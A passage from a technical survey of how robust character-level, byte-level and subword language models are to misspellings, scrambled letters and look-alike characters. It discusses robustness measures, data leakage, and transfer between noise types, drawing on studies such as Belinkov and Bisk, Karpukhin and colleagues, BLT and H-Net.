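| Retained performance | 58% | 47% | A |

Accuracy on altered text is the right measure for choosing a model to use on such text, and by that measure model A is better. The absolute drop in accuracy gives the number of extra errors per hundred questions that altered spelling causes. Someone who already runs one of these models could use the drop to decide whether correcting the spelling first is worthwhile. The absolute drop favours weak models because they have few correct answers to lose.

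The relative drop is the share of correct answers lost, and some of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses. If both models were reduced to guessing every answer, model B's accuracy would fall from 40% to 25%, a relative drop of only 37.5%, while model A's relative drop would be 71%.

Retained performance corrects for guessing. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is the accuracy expected from guessing, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c). When spelling is altered, k falls from 80% to 47% for model A and from 20% to 9% for model B. Retained performance is k on the altered text divided by k on the clean text. Real models don't split questions so neatly into those they can answer and those they guess, but the measure still falls to zero when a model is only guessing.

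Hwang and colleagues multiply this measure by 100 and call it the robustness score. In their tests, a subword Transformer and a plain byte-level one had almost the same accuracy on altered text (30.9% and 30.7%), but their robustness scores were 20.2 and 36.9. The programming results above show a similar mismatch between the two measures. Guessing almost never produces a working program, so c is about zero, and the byte-level model retained 71% of its performance. Another model, trained mainly on compressed text, retained 58% but solved slightly more of the altered problems (19.1%) because its accuracy on the unaltered problems was higher, at 32.9%.

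Even large drops in score are hard to compare across tasks without the chance level. Eger and Benz divided each score on altered text by the score on clean text and marked chance on their charts. At the highest severity, inserting symbols into words lowered RoBERTa's score by more than 80 points in part-of-speech tagging and by 30 in detecting toxic comments. The toxic-comment score started at 0.93 and guessing gives 0.5, so the 30-point drop left the model with only about a third of its advantage over guessing.

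Retained performance becomes unreliable when the clean score is close to chance. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) tested small byte-level models on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of picking the right ending for a short passage. One model scored 28.8% on clean text and 28.0% after random deletions, which gives a retained performance of 78%. The scores varied by about 0.4 and 0.5 points between training runs, and shifting each score up or down by that much gives anything from 59% to 102%. Reporting the plain accuracies or using an easier test is better in such cases.

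### What the model met in training

The same altered test can measure memory or generalisation, depending on the training data. The table shows three conditions, with examples.

| Condition | In the training data | In the test | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen alteration | sch0ol | sch0ol, in a new sentence | The model has learned this spelling |
| New example of a seen family | sch0ol | d0ctor | The model can apply what it learned about 0 and o to other words |
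| Held-out family | schpol and other keyboard slips, but no look-alikes | sch0ol | What the model learned carries over to another kind of change |

A random split of altered sentences into training and test data usually mixes seen alterations with new examples of a seen family, because common words appear in both parts. To separate the two, an evaluator has to split by word as well as by sentence. Whether a family counts as seen also depends on how broadly the evaluator defines it. A model trained on 0 for o but never on 3 for e has seen some look-alike digits, but the substitution in "tr3e" is new to it.

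Eger and Benz compared training on the test family, on one other family, and on all families except the test family. The table shows the average gains over a model trained on clean text, in percentage points of the clean score.

| Task | Same family | One other family | All other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 3 | 10 |
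| Detecting toxic comments | 12 | 7 | 9 |

A defender who doesn't know which alteration will come next should expect gains like those in the last column. Even these may be optimistic, because some of the families overlap. One family shuffles all the letters of a word, and another shuffles only the inner ones. For a word of five different letters, six of the 120 possible orders keep the first and last letters in place, so one full shuffle in 20 is also an inner shuffle or leaves the word unchanged. A model trained on full shuffles has already been trained on some inner ones. The family of human typos from Wikipedia also overlaps with others, since it contains phonetic errors and swapped keys. A stricter test would hold out whole groups of related families.

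### How a held-out family leaks into training

A family of alterations is held out only if it appears nowhere in the model's training data, and web text contains many altered spellings. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such exposure explains why models performed better on their natural-looking MulTypo errors than on random typos. At a typo rate of 70%, Gemma-3-4B solved 38.8% of maths problems with MulTypo errors and 12.0% with random ones. But it solved only 16.4% with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, which should be at least as common in its training data. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace one word with another, so this comparison doesn't show whether exposure explains the difference.

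Substitution tables are another source of leaks. A web page that explains leetspeak may list 3 for e and 7 for t, and a model that has learned the list could decode words it has never seen in that form. The software around the model may also contain such a table. In *TokSuite*, decorative Unicode lettering caused an average relative drop of 53% across 14 models. The drop was only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokenizer, but this reflects the tokenizer more than the network, because the tokenizer converts such characters to ordinary letters before the model receives them.

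A scan for leaks can proceed in four steps:

1. Search the training text for every altered word in the test. The search should compare characters, because a search for matching tokens can miss altered copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) notes that randomly changing the case of letters can easily produce a copy with no tokens in common with the original.
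2. Apply the family's rule in reverse. For look-alike digits, take every string that mixes letters and digits, change 0 to o, 3 to e and so on, and keep those that become dictionary words. This finds "d0ctor" even if the test contains only "sch0ol". It also produces false alarms, such as "3d", which becomes "ed", so someone has to read a sample. For homoglyphs, look for words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters.
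3. Search for the tables themselves, meaning short passages that pair several symbols with the letters they replace.
4. Repeat the search in the fine-tuning data, the examples in the prompt, the data used to choose between versions of the model, and the tokenizer's vocabulary. A tokenizer built from web text may have a single unit for "teh", which shows that the typo was frequent in that text.

After scanning the training text for altered spellings, an evaluator can remove them and retrain the model, or report results separately for spellings that did and did not occur in training. If the training text is secret, the evaluator can do neither, and can only say that a family of alterations was held out of fine-tuning.

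### Test suites, old and new

Moradi and Samwald built a general test suite with seven kinds of change to letters and seven to words. They tested four models, trained only on clean text, on five tasks. The choice of measure again affects how the models compare. When the task was to sort questions by type, one alteration per question lowered RoBERTa's score by an average of 17.1 points, from 93.1%. It lowered the score of ELMo, an older model that builds its words from characters, by 8.8 points, from 84.8%. ELMo looks twice as robust if measured by the drop in score, but both models ended at about 76%.

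Two of their design choices make the scores harder to interpret. First, the severity setting is the maximum number of alterations per text, from one to four, so the same setting can alter a much larger share of a short question than of a long review. Second, one family of alterations replaces words with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, so it applies only to texts that contain a listed word. RoBERTa scored 60.5% on this family, lower than on any other change to letters, but the paper compares this with the score on the whole unaltered test set. The score on the unaltered versions of the same texts would be a fairer baseline.

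Eger and Benz's suite, Zéroe, came a year earlier and covers a wider range of spellings, with ten kinds of alteration that include phonetic respellings and missing vowels. To create look-alikes, Eger and Benz trained a network on small images of about 65,000 Unicode characters and replaced letters with one of their 20 nearest neighbours. Many of these neighbours are rare accented or foreign letters that are hard to type on an ordinary keyboard.

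Newer work uses several test suites. Byte-level models are often tested on HellaSwag with five kinds of noise, following Pagnoni and colleagues, whose settings are close to the earlier ones of Xue and colleagues. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) and Khadangi all use this test. *MambaByte* (2024) had added swaps of neighbouring bytes, but the later HellaSwag test omits them.

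In *TokSuite*, native speakers of five languages wrote the altered versions by hand. Its general part has only 40 basic questions, each in all five languages, chosen because most of the models answered the clean versions correctly. This probably exaggerates the drops in accuracy somewhat, since some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which the models won't repeat as often on the altered versions.

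| Suite | Changes to spelling | Severity | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eger and Benz | Shuffles, inserted symbols, missing letters, joined words, typos, phonetic respellings, look-alikes | Share of words, and sometimes of letters | Repeated letters, changes of case, invisible characters |
| Moradi and Samwald | Typing errors, repeated letters, common misspellings, changes of case | Up to four per text | Look-alikes, deliberate phonetic respelling, spacing |
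| HellaSwag with noise | Deleted or repeated letters, changes of case, spaced-out capitals | Fixed for each family | Any replacement of a letter by a different one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Keyboard slips in 12 languages | Typos per word | All deliberate alterations |
| *TokSuite* | Typos, homoglyphs, repeated letters, invisible characters, decorative lettering | Set by the annotators | Graded levels of severity |

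*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) uses 93 examples of leetspeak alongside keyboard slips, each at two levels of intensity. Otherwise, the popular tests barely cover spellings like "imp0rt@nt". A model could do well on all five parts of the noisy HellaSwag test without having to read a digit as a letter. These suites also mostly apply one type of alteration at a time, while a person trying to get a word past a filter can combine a digit, a dot and a missing vowel in the same word.

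## Does a character-level model trained on one kind of spelling cope with another?

Testing a model on a family of misspellings left out of its training data shows whether it has learned to tolerate altered spelling in general or only the alterations it was trained on. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran the first thorough test of this kind. They trained versions of a character-based translation system on different kinds of misspelling and tested each version on all of them. Training on one kind mostly helped with that kind and similar ones. Later experiments found more transfer between families, depending on which alterations the training text contained and probably also on how much of that text was left unaltered.

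### Five kinds of misspelling and three translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They compared Nematus, a subword system, with two systems that use characters. Char2char reads and writes single characters, while charCNN is a hybrid like the one described earlier and builds a vector for each word using a convolution six letters wide. They trained charCNN on the talks and used ready-made German and Czech versions of the other two.

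They altered the source text in five ways:

- **Swap:** two neighbouring inner letters change places in every word of four or more letters.
- **Inner scramble:** all the letters except the first and last change order at random.
- **Full scramble:** all the letters change order at random.
- **Keyboard slip:** a neighbouring key replaces one letter in every word.
- **Natural errors:** a misspelling that someone really made replaces the word.

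The natural errors came from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing. Belinkov and Bisk turned them into a lookup table and replaced every word in the table, which altered about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and 51% in the Czech one.

The next table gives results for systems trained on clean text. The scores are in BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation.

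| Language and system | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
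| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

With one keyboard slip per word, the German charCNN kept 18% of its clean score and the subword system kept 2%. Reading characters clearly helped, but a system that loses this much to one wrong letter per word isn't robust. The advantage disappeared on natural errors in Czech, where all three systems kept between 39% and 44% of their clean scores. The table shows smaller losses from natural errors than from keyboard slips, but natural errors altered only about half as many words.

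A German speaker who was unfamiliar with the famous scrambled paragraph about Cambridge University had no trouble translating a German version of it. The charCNN trained on clean text translated the same paragraph into a sentence about crude oil and recycling.

Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the spelling first. They tested Google Translate on texts with natural errors, before and after replacing each mistake that Google's spell-checker detected with its first suggestion. In German the score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text, so correction recovered about a third of the loss. In French it recovered less than a fifth (16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3). In Czech the score fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often suggested many inflected forms of a Czech word, and choosing among them would probably have required knowledge of grammar.

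### Which training helps on which test

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on altered text. Each altered training set replaced the clean one and had the same number of sentences. These are the German results, with training sets in the rows and test sets in the columns.

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
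| Swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Inner scrambles | 34.32 | 34.26 | 3.50 | 5.08 | 14.43 |
| Full scrambles | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Full scrambles and keyboard slips | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Full scrambles and natural errors | 32.37 | 32.40 | 32.11 | 4.77 | 33.00 |
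| Keyboard slips and natural errors | 30.39 | 13.51 | 1.53 | 32.23 | 33.46 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on keyboard slips raised the model's score on them from 6.40 to 33.28, close to the clean-trained model's score on clean text. The same model scored 13.88 on natural errors, no better than after clean training, and gained less than a point on swaps.

A model trained on full scrambles scored 33.44 on swaps, but a swap is one of the orders that a full scramble can produce, so the test did not introduce a new kind of misspelling. A model trained on swaps scored only 2.19 on full scrambles. Training on full scrambles also lowered the score on keyboard slips from 6.40 to 3.00.

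The model in the last row gave the paper's most encouraging result. For each of its training sentences, Belinkov and Bisk picked full scrambling, keyboard slips or natural errors at random. It scored about 30 to 32 on every test and translated most of the Cambridge paragraph sensibly, apart from phrases such as "which technology in a word". However, none of these tests used a family of errors held out of training. The mixtures of two kinds are more informative, because each leaves out a kind that appears in the tests. Training on scrambles and keyboard slips raised the score on natural errors by only 1.6 points, while the same mixture gained 1.3 points in French and lost 1.5 in Czech. A model trained on keyboard slips and natural errors still scored only 1.53 on full scrambles.

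Training on the mixture of all three kinds lowered the score on clean German by 3.5 points, perhaps because the mixture contained no sentences left clean on purpose. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) left half of their sentences clean when they trained a German-to-English system with character input. Its score on clean text fell only from 30.7 to 30.6, while its score rose from 25.0 to 29.2 on swaps, from 21.7 to 27.1 on random substitutions and from 5.4 to 20.0 on inner scrambles. Their swaps and substitutions were milder, with a 5% chance at each character.

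Heigold and colleagues found more transfer in a different task, labelling each English word with its grammatical form. Training on random substitutions helped with swaps and scrambles. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambles by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on substitutions. Transfer may be easier in labelling than in translation because a model can often predict a word's grammatical form from the surrounding words. In their German experiments, models trained with 10%, 20% and 30% of characters substituted did about equally well, so the kind of alteration used in training seems to matter more than its rate.

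### Recall of particular misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk used the same lookup table for the training and test texts, so the score of 34.59 after training on natural errors is weak evidence that a character model can learn to read real human misspellings.

The German table lists 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 in total. These misspellings replaced 37% of the words in a 4-million-word training text, so each appeared about 440 times on average, and a model could learn them as vocabulary. Belinkov and Bisk noticed that the training and test misspellings overlapped, and counted the test words that were missing from the training text. Synthetic noise raised the share of such words, but natural errors left it about the same as in clean text. Most of the misspellings in the natural test had therefore appeared in the training text, as most ordinary words had.

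The other languages fit this explanation only loosely. By the same calculation, each misspelling appeared about 60 times in the Czech training text and 12 times in the French. When tested on natural errors, models trained on them reached 83% of the score that a model trained on clean text got on clean text in Czech, 85% in French and 99% in German. German had by far the most repetition and the fullest recovery, but French did slightly better than Czech with much less repetition.

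Recall can't explain everything, though. The table replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the model trained on natural errors almost never saw the standard spelling of those words. Its score fell from 34.59 to 25.79 on clean text, while the clean-trained model lost more than twice as much on natural errors, falling from 34.79 to 14.02. Seeing two or three variants of a word may therefore have helped the model trained on natural errors to recognise another. Splitting the lookup table by word, as described earlier, would show how much this helped.

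### A model that cannot see letter order

Belinkov and Bisk also tried to make a model robust by design. Their meanChar model represents a word by the average of its letters' embeddings e:

v(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ e(cᵢ)

The model averages a word's letters regardless of their order, so it receives the same input for "noise", "nosie" and "iones". Trained on clean text, it scored 27.53 in German on both clean and scrambled text, while charCNN scored 34.79 on clean text and 1.02 on scrambled text. But the average is a crude representation of a word, and in Czech the model scored only 3.73 even on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest this may be because Czech word forms are complex.

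Ignoring letter order did nothing for other alterations. With keyboard slips the German score fell to 3.34, below charCNN's 6.40, and with natural errors it fell to 9.41. Replacing letter a by letter b in a word of n letters moves the average by

(e(b) − e(a)) / n

which is a small step for a long word. But many other words also lie a small step away, and clean training gives the model no reason to treat the new point as the old word.

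Training meanChar on altered text gave erratic results. Adding keyboard slips to the training text raised the French score on slips from 4.27 to 29.75, but the German score only from 3.34 to 8.84. Adding fully scrambled words as well cut the French score on slips to 11.09. The model ignores letter order, so it represents a scrambled word and a clean one identically. Adding scrambles was therefore equivalent to replacing some of the slips with clean text, which should have been harmless. Some of these training runs probably went badly, so the model's failures after training are weak evidence about designs that ignore letter order.

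The charCNN model can use letter order but seems to have learned to ignore it when that was useful. A convolutional filter with the same weights at every position in its window adds up the letters regardless of their order. Belinkov and Bisk measured how much the weights varied across the six positions. They varied least after training on full scrambles, much more after training on keyboard slips or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount after training on all three. One network may have handled several kinds of noise at once by having some filters ignore order and others use it.

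### Synthetic training that helped with natural errors

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result on natural errors after training only with synthetic ones. Their Transformer built each source word's representation from its characters with a convolution. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They used natural errors only in the test, so the model could not have memorised them from the altered training text.

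| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | Clean training | Synthetic noise in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
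| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest noise level, the training recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The German system was still more than 10 points below its clean score.

Synthetic training lowered the score on clean German by 0.67 points. Interpolating between the first two rows suggests that it starts to help in German when about 1.8% of words are misspelled, though differences this small could be chance. That threshold may help to explain why Karpukhin and colleagues found no clear benefit on Reddit posts, where the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone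 Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that only 2.18% of the English words in that collection are misspelled. Many of the other words that differ from standard text are new words, names or abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which single-letter noise doesn't resemble.

The choice of alterations probably explains much of the difference from the results of Belinkov and Bisk, whose synthetic noise included no deletions or insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on one kind of noise at a time, and on the full mixture with one kind removed at a time. These are the scores at the highest level of natural errors, where training on clean text gave 12.49 and training on the full mixture gave 23.34.

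| Kind of noise | Only this kind in training | All kinds except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, training on the mixture gained only 2.5 points over clean training, close to the 1.6 points that Belinkov and Bisk got in German from scrambles and keyboard slips. In their sample of about 40 German errors, 32% were missing letters and 34% came from how words sound. A good part of the natural errors were deletions, so deletion was not really a held-out family in the later study.

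Insertions helped even though few natural errors in the sample added a letter, so overlap doesn't explain the benefit. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions both change the distances between the remaining letters, so the convolution has to learn to tolerate shifted patterns. The effect of substitutions is harder to explain, because on their own they didn't help with natural errors, yet removing them from the mixture lowered the score by 3 points.

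The studies also differed in ways that nobody tested separately. Karpukhin and colleagues kept more than half of the words clean and generated new noise each time a sentence appeared in training, while Belinkov and Bisk altered each training text once and reused it. The share of clean text may well matter. Training with swaps alone raised the score on natural errors by 1.6 points when 90% of the training text was clean, but lowered it by 0.7 points in Belinkov and Bisk's study, which put a swap in every word long enough to have one.

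### When training on one alteration makes another worse

In *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested transfer on a simpler task. Their model, MUDE, receives a sentence with altered words and picks each original word from a fixed vocabulary. They trained it on English newspaper text, altering the inner letters of every word longer than three letters. The table gives the percentage of words MUDE recognised.

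| Trained on | Scrambles | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambles | 98.8 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 71.4 |
| Deletions | 90.8 | 95.9 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Insertions | 94.8 | 77.3 | 97.2 | 82.9 |
| Substitutions | 91.7 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 90.5 |
| All four kinds, anywhere in the word | 96.5 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 91.5 |

MUDE's character-level component ignores letter order, as meanChar does, so a scrambled word is the same input as the correctly spelled one. The first row therefore shows how a model trained on clean spelling would do, and the first column how each model would do on clean text.

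Compared with that first row, training on deletions raised accuracy on substitutions by more than 10 points but lowered it on insertions by 12. Training on insertions likewise helped with substitutions and hurt with deletions. A possible explanation is that, by Bayes' rule, the best guess at the original word w depends partly on q(w′ | w), the probability that the alteration turns w into w′, and training teaches the model the q of its own training data. If every long word in training has lost a letter, the model learns that the original is always longer than the input, but when a letter has been inserted, the original is shorter. For a model that ignores order, a substitution is a deletion plus an insertion, so training on either should help with substitutions. The reverse holds only partly, because training on substitutions helped with deletions but lowered accuracy on insertions by 11 points.

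Small differences in the table mean little. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on full scrambles. The model cannot distinguish these from inner scrambles, yet this version's scores differed from those in the first row by up to about two points. Training on all four kinds of alteration gave at least 91% on every test, but, as with the mixture in the translation study, each test used a kind of alteration that was in the training data.

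### Larger and newer models

All of these models are small and old by current standards. The German charCNN was trained on 210,000 sentences. Several studies since 2024 have revisited the question with larger models, but those models use subwords, so these studies don't show how a large byte-level model would perform.

Peters and Martins retested translation systems on swaps, deletions, repeated letters and keyboard slips. They measured quality with COMET, a learned score. All the systems scored 88 to 90 when translating clean German text into English. Peters and Martins then fitted a line to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error.

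| System | Swap | Deletion | Repeated letter | Keyboard slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, a small model for one language pair | 66 | 54 | 35 | 64 |
| Tower, 7 billion parameters | 29 | 19 | 4 | 29 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 18 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Neither Tower nor NLLB used training designed for robustness. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS on character swaps in English-to-French translation, while a version of NLLB of about the same size did much better. The large models' training text may have contained many misspellings, in which case none of these families of misspellings was held out. Peters and Martins still call it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors.

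Natural typos still reduce performance somewhat. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used typos from Wikipedia's edit history and found that mT5 models were the most robust, while BLOOM and Falcon were more vulnerable, especially at finding names in text. When Zhao and colleagues added keyboard typos to 10% of words, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and the largest lost 3.7%.

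*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that training on simple deliberate disguises transfers to harder ones. A classifier fine-tuned on toxic comments disguised with two obfuscation rules each did better overall than versions fine-tuned on more heavily disguised comments. Classifiers trained only on disguised comments also worked well on plain ones. Transfer to new combinations of rules, as here, is easier than transfer to a new rule.

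Tao and colleagues found that training a sentence-embedding model on character noise helped only with character noise. Training it on a mixture of character noise, keyboard slips and word noise protected against character noise just as well and kept it robust to word noise. But in language models, they found that training on deleted words helped with character noise too.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent equivalent to Belinkov and Bisk's grid in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B, a model that writes programs, on instructions with one kind of alteration and tested it on the others. The table gives the percentage of 161 programming problems that the model solved.

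| Fine-tuned on | Clean | Typos | Swaps | Changed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Clean instructions | 21.3 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Typos | 18.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Swaps | 18.6 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Changed case | 19.6 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

Here it hardly matters whether the training text matches the test text. The model fine-tuned on clean instructions solved the most problems when they contained typos or swaps, and training on altered text helped only when the case was changed. One point is fewer than two problems, so most of the differences between the fine-tuned models are too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on altered text improves robustness, mainly because it reduces the relative drop in score. For typos, it cut that drop from 18% to 9%, but the smaller drop reflects the model's lower score on clean problems,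 and the model also solved slightly fewer of the problems with typos.

Averaged over six models, the success rate on altered problems was 6.2% before fine-tuning, 26.3% after fine-tuning on clean instructions and 26.8% after fine-tuning on a mixture of altered spellings, words and sentences. Clean instructions are very unlikely to have taught the models to read misspellings. The models could probably already read most of them, and fine-tuning probably taught them to respond to the request anyway. That may not hold for other models, since Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised scores but did not seem to make models more robust to typos.

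## Are byte-level language models trained on clean text more robust than subword models?

Byte-level language models usually lose less performance on altered spelling than subword models trained on the same text. However, most of the measured advantage comes from changes in letter case, and the advantage is small or absent for substitutions such as 0 for o. Subword models trained on far more text have also matched byte-level models on several kinds of alteration.

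### ByT5: noise in fine-tuning and noise only at test

Xue and colleagues compared ByT5 with mT5, the subword model whose design they had adapted. They altered text in five ways: deleting about 10% of the characters, repeating about 20% of them, capitalising everything, choosing the case of each letter at random, and writing in capitals with spaces between the letters. The models had two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions from a passage.

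In the first experiments, the text was altered in the same way for fine-tuning and testing. Random case lowered mT5's score by 25.7 points on the first task and 14.3 on the second, but lowered ByT5's by only 1.5 and 0.2. The number of possible spellings helps explain the gap. "Important" can be capitalized in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and a subword tokenizer may split many of them differently. A byte-level model only has to learn that the two bytes for each letter are interchangeable, which for English means 26 pairs.

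That result shows how easily each model learns to handle altered text, but not how robust it is after training only on clean text. Xue and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the models on clean text and added noise only at test time. ByT5's performance again dropped less than mT5's. Changing the case of letters hurt ByT5 little, but writing the text in capitals separated by spaces hurt it a lot. They excluded question answering from this test because a model trained to copy answers from a passage can't be expected to correct their spelling.

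ByT5 runs its whole network on every byte. Models that group bytes into chunks might handle a wrong letter differently.

### How BLT groups bytes

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues groups bytes into patches and processes them in five steps:

1. A small language model, with 100 million parameters, estimates how uncertain each byte is, given the bytes before it.
2. A new patch starts wherever this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In a variant, a patch starts wherever the uncertainty rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next.
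3. A light encoder represents each byte by its own embedding plus six more, one for each string of three to eight bytes that ends there.
4. An attention layer combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
5. The large network processes these patch vectors, and a light decoder turns its output back into bytes.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p(v) is the probability that the small model gives to byte value v at position i, then

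H(i) = − Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

H is high when many continuations are plausible. In the name "George R.R. Martin", H exceeds the threshold at both G and the first e, so the G forms a patch by itself and the rest of the name forms another.

Because H(i) depends only on earlier bytes, the zero in "imp0rtant" cannot move any boundary up to and including its own position. A subword tokenizer, by contrast, may split "imp" differently because of what follows it. After the zero, the small model's next-byte entropy is probably higher, so BLT may start extra patches there. The large network would then run more steps on the word, which might help it identify the intended word.

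The extra embeddings in step 3 work against this because they make BLT rely on short letter patterns, which a wrong letter breaks. A byte in the middle of a text belongs to 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 33 of the strings that BLT looks up, so one substitution changes 33 of these embeddings as well as the byte's own. BLT finds them with a hash function, which assigns every possible string to one of a fixed number of slots, so a string that never occurred in training gets a vector learned from other strings.

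### How H-Net groups bytes

Hwang and colleagues object that BLT needs a separately trained model and hand-tuned thresholds. Their H-Net learns its boundaries along with everything else. An encoder first reads the bytes in order and produces a vector for each one, which can also carry information about earlier bytes. A routing component then compares neighbouring vectors. With q and k as two learned transformations of these vectors, the boundary score at position t is

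p(t) = ½ · (1 − cos(q(t), k(t−1)))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. H-Net starts a chunk where p(t) is at least 0.5, meaning the cosine is zero or negative. It passes on only the vector at each boundary. An extra term in the training loss keeps the average chunk length near a target.

After the main network has processed the chunks, H-Net blends each result z with the previous blended result:

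z̄(t) = P(t) · z(t) + (1 − P(t)) · z̄(t−1)

Here P(t) is the boundary score of the chunk. H-Net uses only the new chunk when the boundary is certain (P(t) = 1) and keeps half of the earlier result when it is doubtful (P(t) = 0.5). Hwang and colleagues introduced this blending to stabilize training, but it might also limit the damage when an unexpected character causes a low-scoring, misplaced boundary. When they removed some of the spaces from an example text, H-Net still often put boundaries between the words.

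Unlike an ordinary subword model, both designs compute a chunk's vector from its characters, so "important" and "imp0rtant" can receive similar vectors. Experiments are needed to check whether they do after training on clean text.

### BLT against two subword models

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on HellaSwag with almost the same five alterations that Xue and colleagues used. They applied each alteration to the passage, the possible endings or both, then averaged the three scores. They compared BLT with a Llama 3 subword model they trained on the same data, and with Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much. All three models have about 8 billion parameters.

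| HellaSwag accuracy (%) | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Spaced-out capitals | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Deleted characters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random case | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Published average of the five | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
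| Retained performance | 59% | 71% | 71% |

For BLT, retained performance is (64.3 − 25) / (80.6 − 25) = 71%.

BLT's published average seems slightly wrong, because its five scores average 65.1. That figure also fits the paper's statement that BLT led the equal-data model by 8 points on average. With 65.1, BLT retains 72%, so the comparison changes little.

With equal data, BLT did better on every alteration. But the two systems differed in more than their input units, and two of these differences may have helped BLT. Hwang and colleagues note that its string embeddings add about 3 billion parameters, although looking them up takes little computation. Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered the patching threshold after training, which improved BLT's scores but made it run its large network more often.

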